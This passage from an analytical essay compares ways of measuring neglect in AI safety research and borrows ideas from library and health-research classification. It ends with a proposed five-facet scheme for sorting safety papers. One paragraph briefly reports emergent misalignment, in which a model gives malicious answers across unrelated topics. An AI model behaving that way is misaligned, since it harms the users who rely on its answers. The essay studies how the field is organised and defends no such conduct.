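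The scoring may also favour narrow sub-areas, though this is an inference that the survey did not test. A project with $10 million can fund a large share of the useful work on one kind of evaluation, but only a small share of the work on "verifiable and robust AI architectures", a much broader entry that scored 3.33 for tractability. The formula requires narrower sub-areas to score lower on importance to compensate, but the ratings don't ensure this. An expert can strongly agree that cyber evaluations, biological evaluations and dangerous-capability evaluations as a whole would each significantly reduce risk, and all three would score 5. Narrowness alone doesn't guarantee a high score, since specialised topics in the theory of deep learning came last. But the scores are a poor basis for comparing sub-areas of very different sizes.

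The survey had no question about neglectedness, but the summary on the publisher's website, IAPS's *Expert Survey*, describes evaluations, scalable oversight and multi-agent work as "currently undercapitalized relative to risk". An extra $10 million should do more where there is little money already, so the tractability question gives some evidence of neglectedness, but only indirectly. Of the 31 participants who favoured research on anticipating dangerous capabilities, only five wrote that lack of funding for talented people was the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, two and a half times the survey's hypothetical investment.

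The result for multi-agent research also depends on how the category is drawn. Every sub-area in "multi-agent interactions" ranks in the top 30, but two sub-areas outside it that deal with incentives and communication among agents, both partly about mechanism design, rank 56th and 64th. Grouping all of these together would make the result much less uniform.

### Two older sets of scores

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch scored how neglected ten research areas were in 2015 and 2020, and forecast their scores for 2030. He called the scores, which go up to 10, entirely subjective, and they are now useful mainly as history.

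| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* came out two years later and gave its highest neglectedness rating to seven of its 12 areas: honesty, averseness to power, moral decision-making, automated moral philosophy, cyberdefence, forecasting for political leaders, and cooperative AI.

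Critch and Hendrycks could both have been right about how neglected multi-agent research was, because they rated categories of different sizes. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a middling neglect score and expected the neglect to disappear. That category includes many kinds of work on training agents that interact, much of it useful for products. Hendrycks rated cooperative AI as highly neglected because few researchers worked on it. As the 2022 post defines it, cooperative AI is a small part of multi-agent reinforcement learning, concerned with preventing failures of cooperation. Preference learning and moral decision-making differ in the same way. Critch gave preference learning a 1, partly because advertisers have always wanted to know what people prefer, while the 2022 post says that only a handful of people worked on moral decision-making.

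Critch's scores also mix two meanings of neglect. Human-robot interaction was an established field in 2020, but Critch gave it a 4 because, in Critch's view, nearly all AI researchers should move into it. Judged by its absolute size, it would have received a 3. The 4 measures how far the field is from an ideal, so someone with the same facts but different ideals would give a different score.

Later evidence supports some of these judgements. Interpretability is now the largest category in both conference counts, so Critch was right to expect its neglect to fall. Agent foundations has stayed small. Research on interacting agents has become more visible since 2022, with its own top-level category in the 2025 *Shallow Review* and new headings in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, although neither gives a funding total. The old rating for cyberdefence is out of date because general-purpose models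 now repair most of the vulnerabilities in some tests. 80,000 Hours would class much of the work that made this possible as indirect effort, since the people improving those models have many other aims. Accountability is harder to check because none of its four sub-areas in the IAPS survey received enough ratings to count.

### Papers, staff and money

The 2022 post gives a short reason for each rating, but uses different measures. It rates power-averseness as neglected because only a handful of people work on it. Anomaly detection gets a middle rating partly because its most cited paper had little more than 1,000 citations, compared with over 10,000 for a paper on adversarial robustness. The post rates transparency as crowded because it has plenty of funding and a large community. For cyberdefence, the reason is that security researchers lack computing power, which could also happen in a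 field with thousands of people.

Which of two research areas looks more neglected to a funder can depend on whether the funder counts staff or papers. Arb Research estimates that far more staff work on the everyday correction of model behaviour than on interpretability, but the conference counts show many more papers on interpretability than on alignment training, which makes alignment training look like the more neglected area. The categories do not match exactly, but the most likely explanation is that many people who correct models inside companies are improving products and publish little about it.

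80,000 Hours advises using whichever measure shows the most resources. A problem that attracts $10 billion a year but only 1,000 full-time staff is crowded, despite its small staff. This is a good rule when the figures exist, but for most safety agendas nobody has published a spending figure, and a company's spending on its own models is especially hard to find. Company secrecy also limits Strauss and colleagues' count of company research on deployed systems.

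### Testing whether a gap is real

It would be wrong to dismiss every claim of neglect as a trick of categories. Researchers follow their training, their friends and the available grants, so some good ideas surely get less attention than they deserve. AE Studio, a software company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, supports this view with a simple model. If there are n unexplored approaches and each has an independent probability p of being crucial, then:

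probability that at least one is crucial = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 approaches at 1% each, the result is about 63%. With 1,000 it is over 99%.

The model has the same weakness as the neglectedness formula. If someone describes the 100 approaches as ten broader ones and still gives each a 1% chance, the result falls to about 10%. The probability given to each approach has to rise as the approaches become broader, just as importance has to fall when an area is split. The approaches may also fail together, since several of AE Studio's ideas draw on brain science and would all be less likely to work if lessons from brains did not carry over to artificial networks.

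AE Studio's explanation of why a gap exists is more persuasive than its arithmetic. It wants to study how the brain produces empathy and other helpful social behaviour, and suspects that alignment researchers overlook this because most of them trained in mathematics and computer science. O'Brien and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the gap in research on hidden capabilities. A developer may prefer to understate what its model can do to meet regulations, so it has little reason to search hard for capabilities it hasn't found. Explanations like these help distinguish a gap that researchers have missed from one they have good reason to leave.

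One way to check whether a gap is real is to redraw the categories and count again. The gap should count as real if it still appears under several schemes, at broader and narrower levels of detail, and by more than one measure. If it disappears after one of these changes, the reason may be informative.

Agent foundations, which includes *Logical Induction*, is a good case to examine because many lists mention it. Schemes based on kinds of failure or lifecycle stages have no place for it, so they can't show whether it is neglected. When a scheme does have a category for it, that category is small, as in the two conference counts, though these counts are not really independent. Of the 38 agendas that the *Shallow Review* labels by approach, only three use mathematics or philosophy.

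The learning-theoretic agenda, a narrower category within agent foundations, also looks neglected, since Arb Research estimates that three people work on it. A broader category may not. Agent foundations draws on decision theory and game theory, and Critch's examples of good work include groups at Duke and Cornell as well as MIRI. A category that included all academic research on those subjects would be large. But most of that research has other purposes, so work aimed directly at AI safety is still neglected.

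There are few conference papers on agent foundations, but enough forum posts to dominate the foundations cluster that Kirchner and colleagues found. Critch thought in 2020 that about half the world's progress in agent foundations came from MIRI, which had only a small team working on it. The area therefore does seem short of people, but whether it is short of writing depends on whether forum posts count. These measures do not cover funding.

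Agent foundations mostly passes the test, but the test covers only neglectedness, not importance or tractability. The 11 experts who rated embedded agency, a central topic in agent foundations, gave it 3.55 for importance and 3.09 for tractability. The survey's two-year horizon puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this problem for long-term research in general. Critch considered agent foundations the most neglected of the ten areas, but scored its helpfulness for preventing an existential catastrophe at 3 out of 10. He valued it more for what it teaches researchers about the problem.

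## What the theory of classification offers

An empty category may mark a real gap in the research, or it may be one that nothing could ever fill. Librarians, biologists and social scientists faced the problem of telling these apart long before AI safety existed, and some of their methods apply here too.

### Starting from concepts or from cases

The sociologist Kenneth Bailey distinguished two ways of making classes in *Typologies and Taxonomies* (1994). Open Measure's *Taxonomy (Dictionary Entry)* quotes the distinction as "a typology is conceptual while a taxonomy is empirical". Someone building a typology defines the categories before looking for cases, while someone building a taxonomy collects cases and then groups them by similarity, often with statistics. Specification, robustness and assurance form a typology in this sense, and the five clusters that Kirchner and colleagues found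 with k-means form a taxonomy. Most writers, including those on AI safety, use the two words interchangeably.

The difference matters for empty categories. A cluster always has members. Open Measure's *Conceptual Classification (Dictionary Entry)* reports Bailey's view that the cells of a typology stand for concepts rather than actual cases. A cell can therefore make sense even when it is empty, like the one problem on davidad's list that no agenda addresses.

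Classes also differ in what their members have in common. A monothetic class is defined by necessary and sufficient features. Triangles, for example, are the polygons with three sides. In a polythetic class, members share many features, but no feature has to belong to all of them. Many research agendas are polythetic. Suppose one paper uses interpretability to study deception, a second uses interpretability on AI agents, and a third studies deception in AI agents. Each pair of papers shares a feature, but no feature is common to all three.

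Sutcliffe (1994), in *On the logical necessity and priority of a monothetic conception of class*, rejected polythetic accounts as inadequate. For sorting papers, the practical trade-off matters more than the logic. A monothetic definition gives coders a rule to apply, but a polythetic group is often closer to how researchers see their own field. A catalogue can use rules to define its categories and add the names of agendas as loose tags.

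### Ranganathan's facets

Older library schemes list subjects in advance and give each a number. In 1933 S. R. Ranganathan, a librarian in Madras, published the Colon Classification, in which a cataloguer describes a book separately on several dimensions, called facets, and joins the results with punctuation marks. The scheme therefore doesn't have to list each combination in advance. Ranganathan eventually settled on five fundamental categories: personality (roughly, the main thing studied), matter, energy (an action or process), space and time. For a work on treating tuberculosis of the lungs in India in 1950, the cataloguer records the organ, the disease, the treatment, the country and the date.

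Five facets with six values each require only 30 definitions but can express 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. A library has to put the facets in a fixed order because a book can stand in only one place on the shelf, but someone searching a database can begin with whichever facet matters most to them.

### A procedure with a stopping rule

Facets can still be arbitrary. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) surveyed 73 papers that proposed classifications in computing and business, and judged that 24 relied on intuition. They proposed a procedure to replace intuition. They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two values, in which every object has exactly one value on each dimension. They aim for useful taxonomies and think nobody can define a "correct" one.

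1. Choose a "meta-characteristic", the broad property from which all the dimensions must follow. It depends on the purpose. A buyer who cares about a computer's power needs to know its memory and speed, while one who cares about ease of use needs to know about its interface.
2. Decide on the conditions for stopping.
3. Choose whether to start from objects or from concepts.
4. Select some objects, or propose some dimensions.
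5. Look for features that distinguish the objects, or check the proposed dimensions against real objects.
6. Create or revise the taxonomy.
7. Stop if the conditions are met. Otherwise return to step 3.

Their worked example begins with three uses of a mobile phone: voice calls, messaging and television. One dimension is timing, since calls and television happen in real time and messaging does not. Another is the direction of information, which flows both ways in calls and messaging but only towards the user in television. Because this round added new dimensions, the stopping rule required another round with more applications.

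There are eight objective stopping conditions. The researcher must have examined all the objects or a representative sample. The last round must not have added, merged or split any dimensions or values, or merged or split any objects. Every value must have at least one object, and no dimension, value or combination of values may appear twice. The five subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is concise, distinguishes objects well enough, covers the whole domain, is easy to extend, and helps to explain the objects. Nickerson and colleagues recognise that the first two conflict, because extra dimensions separate objects better but make the taxonomy harder to use.

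Requiring every value to have an object is a poor rule for finding neglected research, because it would delete the empty problem from davidad's list. But the rule applies to single values, not to combinations of them, and Nickerson and colleagues suggest that an empty combination may point to an opportunity for a new application.

Eight years after the method was published, *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers were still applying it inconsistently and without enough transparency.

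### "Other" and its consequences

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications in daily use, including the international list of causes of death, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). They found no working system that met the textbook ideal of one consistent principle with mutually exclusive and complete categories. Real systems depend on residual categories such as "other" and "not elsewhere classified". These let a doctor record uncertainty instead of inventing a precise cause of death. But a doctor in a hurry may also use them to save time, and the cases recorded under them become hard to count.

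Bowker and Star also showed that classifications change the work they describe. A group of nurses drew up a standard list of nursing interventions, partly so that hospital records would show work that managers had overlooked. The list made this work easier to defend, but also easier to monitor and control. Classification may be changing AI safety research in a similar way. Silva and Oduro chose their narrow definition of safety because it had come to dominate the leading AI companies' frameworks and the field's research agendas. If funders use counts based on that definition, researchers will have a reason to describe their work in its terms.

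Philosophers disagree about whether any categories exist independently of our purposes. Gold is the usual candidate, because knowing that a sample is gold allows a chemist to predict its melting point and many other properties, whereas whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. One test of a category is therefore whether knowing that something belongs to it lets us infer things we haven't checked. Nickerson and colleagues consider this predictive power desirable but not essential, and argue that biology's Linnaean taxonomy lacks it. Their example is odd, because knowing that an animal is a mammal lets us infer a good deal about it.

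Emergent misalignment does fairly well on the test. A model that gives malicious answers about car maintenance will probably also give malicious answers about money, and researchers have found related internal features in models from different developers. "Misuse" does worse, because fraud and bioweapons may have little in common technically, but the category is still useful to a company deciding which users to watch. A research classification scheme can include both kinds of category, as long as people don't treat the second kind as a discovery about AI.

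### How Britain classifies health research

British health funders have used a faceted scheme, the Health Research Classification System, since the UK Clinical Research Collaboration created it in 2004. Coders classify each award on two dimensions. One has 21 health categories, such as cancer and infection. The other has eight kinds of research activity, such as prevention and treatment evaluation, divided into 48 finer codes.

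An award can have up to five health categories and two activities (four for a large programme). Analysts divide the money equally among the codes. In an example from the UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023), an award of £10,000 with two codes on each dimension becomes four entries of £2,500. The totals are correct, but as *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme* points out, equal shares ignore how relevant each code is to the project.

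*United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data* (Carter, Sherbon and Viney, 2016) describes how the funders tried to keep coding consistent. For the first analysis, two coders independently classified each of about 9,900 awards. Staff then reviewed and standardised the results, which became training material. The second analysis had no double coding, and the third had it for over 30% of awards. Coding still varied between coders despite training and guidance. Coding took about 12 minutes per award, and the estimated cost of the whole exercise fell from £19.36 to £4.75 per award over the three rounds.

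The categories are deliberately broad. Alzheimer's disease, for example, has no code of its own and falls under "neurological". Carter and colleagues argue that finer codes would take a lot of staff time and defeat the purpose of a national overview. But the system was too coarse when UKRI (2021), the national research funding agency, wanted to study research on the social and environmental causes of ill health, so the agency had to apply a new set of codes to the same awards.

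The first analysis showed that prevention received 2.5% of direct spending in 2004/05, while two kinds of basic research received more than two-thirds. In 2006 a government review used these figures to recommend that future funding increases favour turning discoveries into treatments. By 2022 prevention had risen to 7.1%, and the two kinds of basic research had fallen to about 45%.

The funders also credit the analysis with helping to make the case for the National Prevention Research Initiative, which spent £34 million on 74 projects. But the initiative began in October 2004 and the analysis came out in 2006, so the published figures cannot have prompted its launch, though they may have supported its later rounds. Carter and colleagues estimate that the initiative explains only about half of the growth in prevention spending up to 2014. Vaccine research during the pandemic contributed to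 the later rise.

A low share also doesn't prove that a subject deserves more money. The 2022 analysis therefore compares spending with the burden of disease, measured in healthy years lost to illness and early death. Infection received 15.4% of spending but caused 4.0% of the British burden. The gap looks reasonable given the worldwide burden of infection and the risk of another pandemic.

A residual category also distorts this comparison. The largest health category, with 24.8% of spending, is "generic health relevance". According to Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?*, many grants end up there because they fit nowhere else. No disease corresponds to it, so the spending shares in the comparison add up to about 75%, while the burden shares add up to 100%. This is partly why most diseases look underfunded. Cancer's share of spending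 is 16.8%, close to its 17.6% share of the burden, but it rises to over 22% if the total excludes generic research.

The categories also have political uses. Stroke has its own category partly because a stroke research network needed one. UKRI's *Health research* observes that charities like to open their appeals with the small percentage of research money that goes to their cause. Any charity can make that percentage smaller, and its appeal more striking, by asking for a narrower category.

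### Five facets for AI safety research

A scheme for safety research can borrow from all of this. The one here is meant to let someone who starts from a danger or a technique find the research and compare it with the alternatives. Each facet has six values.

| Facet | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Danger addressed | What harm should the work reduce? | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks; several; other |
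| Source of failure | What would bring the harm about? | Wrong objective or feedback; bad generalisation; weakness to attack; dangerous capability; interaction between systems; other |
| Technique | What does the research mainly develop or use? | Training; interpretability; safeguards outside the model; testing; theory; other |
| Lifecycle stage | When would the method act? | Data collection; training; testing; use; repair; other |
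| Assumption and standard | Does the work assume methods like today's, and how does it judge success? | Prosaic or general, each with an average-case standard, a worst-case standard or none |

The first facet takes its main values from Google DeepMind's four areas of risk. "Other" includes work for which the question has no clear answer. The last facet combines two questions. Separating them would be cleaner and would still give 2 × 3 = 6 combinations.

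The next table shows where the eight test papers fall in the older schemes, and then their values on the five facets. Where a scheme's makers did not classify a paper, the entry is based on their definitions.

| Scheme or facet | Circuit Tracing | Persona Features | Constitutional Classifiers | Prover-Estimator Debate | Distillation | Cyberattacks | Multi-Agent Risks | Logical Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
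| Specification, robustness, assurance | Assurance | Specification | Robustness | Assurance | Robustness | None | None | None |
| Four categories of 2021 | Monitoring | Alignment | Robustness | Alignment | Alignment or monitoring | Monitoring | Systemic safety | None |
| Outer or inner alignment | Neither | Both | Neither | Outer | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Google DeepMind's areas of risk | Several | Misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment | Misuse | Misuse | Structural | None |
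| *Shallow Review*, 2025 | White-box | Black-box and white-box | Black-box | Black-box and "make AI solve it" | Black-box | Evaluations | Multi-agent | Theory |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Development | Development | Control or development | Development | Development | Risk assessment | Societal resilience | None |
| Prosaic or foundational | Prosaic | Prosaic | Prosaic | Prosaic | Prosaic | Prosaic | Neither | Foundational |
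| **Facet: danger** | Several | Misalignment | Misuse | Misalignment | Misuse | Misuse | Structural | Other |
| **Facet: source** | Other | Generalisation | Attack | Objective | Capability | Capability | Interaction | Other |
| **Facet: technique** | Interpretability | Interpretability | Safeguards | Training | Training | Testing | Theory | Theory |
| **Facet: stage** | Testing | Testing | Use | Training | Training | Testing | Use | Other |
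| **Facet: assumption, standard** | Prosaic, none | Prosaic, average | Prosaic, worst | Prosaic, worst | Prosaic, worst | Prosaic, none | General, none | General, worst |

The distillation paper and the cyberattack study concern the same danger and source of failure but differ in technique and stage. A developer worried about a model's dangerous skills could find both with one search, along with papers on filtering training data.

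With facets, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* can be classified as both interpretability and a study of a failure. The cause of that failure is still disputed, and "wrong objective or feedback" would be a defensible value for the paper's source facet. *Logical Induction* does not fit five of the seven older schemes. It gets "other" on three facets, but its values for technique and standard describe it well enough for a reader to find it.

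The table loses some information. It records only the worst-case half of the debate protocol's guarantee. *Circuit Tracing* gets "several" for danger, so a count by danger includes it only once. But "several" could easily become a large catch-all like "generic health relevance", so anyone publishing totals by danger should state how much research is classified as "several".

This scheme is unfinished by the standard of Nickerson and colleagues. The eight papers use only 25 of its 30 values, and they are a poor sample of the field because they were chosen as awkward cases to test other schemes.

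### Seven thousand cells

The scheme's 7,776 combinations far outnumber the papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the conference tracker, found 2,328 safety papers. If each paper goes in one cell, at least 7,776 − 2,328 = 5,448 cells stay empty, which is 70%. That minimum requires every paper to have a cell to itself. If the papers fell into cells at random, some would share, and about 74% of cells would be empty:

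expected empty cells = 7,776 × (1 − 1/7,776)²³²⁸ ≈ 5,764

Real papers gather in popular combinations, so the true figure would be higher still.

An empty cell therefore does not by itself show that an area of AI safety is neglected. Some combinations hardly make sense, such as a filter around a finished model that acts during data collection. Others are possible but pointless, and some may contain work that never appears at conferences. The total of 5,448 empty cells depends on how many categories the scheme combines, so it is not a count of neglected areas.

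The British system avoids most of this because its main codes have only 21 × 8 = 168 combinations. Its 18,023 awards in 2022 average 107 per combination, while the safety scheme averages 0.3 papers per cell. Reading the safety scheme two facets at a time would help. Danger and technique together make 36 cells, which average about 65 papers each. An empty cell among those would be worth examining to see whether the combination is possible, whether anyone has tried it, and how valuable it would be.

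Fewer facets can mislead in the opposite direction. The tracker lists only three papers under "biorisk", but it gives each paper a single subdomain, and some subdomains are techniques. A paper on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens could easily end up under safeguards instead. If danger and technique were separate facets, the paper would appear under both, and a count of work on biological risks would be more informative.

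### Readers, coders and a young field

A faceted scheme is hard to take in. A newcomer can remember three categories after one reading, but not five questions with 30 possible answers. Ranganathan's own scheme greatly influenced the theory of cataloguing, yet few libraries outside India adopted it. This difficulty matters most in a printed survey. On a website, readers need only choose the one or two facets they care about, and an introduction for newcomers can still use three simple categories.

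Coders will also disagree more often when they have more to decide. If two coders agree on 85% of papers for each facet, and disagreements on one facet are independent of those on the others, they will agree on all five facets for only 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of papers. Partial agreement is still useful, since a dispute about the source of failure doesn't affect a count by technique. But a facet with poor agreement should not appear in published totals, so someone has to measure agreement separately for each facet.

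Evidence from elsewhere is mildly encouraging. *Where Does AI Innovation Go?* (2026) used a language model to label papers on AI and music by application and technical method, and the labels matched agreed human labels about 94% of the time on each. But the kind of music software a paper describes is probably much easier to recognise than the reason an AI system might fail. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of 683 papers, is closer in subject. It uses a record with five fields to decide where each paper belongs, but no second reader classified the papers independently, so the rate of agreement is unknown.

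Written rules with borderline examples help. ETO had staff label articles using its definition of AI safety and revised the definition over several rounds. The revised definition excludes any article whose argument or relevance to AI is unclear. The British practice of coding a sample twice would also be feasible. At 12 minutes per paper, one person could code all 2,328 papers in about 470 hours, though coding five facets would take longer than coding two.

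The most serious objection is that a scheme could narrow a field too early. Researchers might choose topics that fit the existing categories, and funders might overlook work that fits none. A scheme based on the literature in 2020 would have featured attacks on image classifiers prominently and had no place for emergent misalignment, which nobody had yet described.

Dated versions are a partial answer. Arb Research's *Methodology* calls its taxonomy "specific to this year" and keeps inactive agendas in a "graveyard", so ideas that go out of fashion stay on record. An open "other" category with a short written description can collect work that doesn't fit the existing scheme. Maintainers can review these papers for each new version and add a value when enough of them are similar.

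Each revision of a scheme makes comparisons over time harder. British funders could follow prevention research for 18 years because they kept the category, but about half the awards in the last two analyses were coded automatically, and the funders warn that a change of method can look like a change in research. Maintainers of a safety scheme could keep the old codes and also apply each new version to older papers. Language models can do this with little work, but a model trained on earlier human codes will tend to repeat their judgements, including mistakes that the new version was meant to correct.
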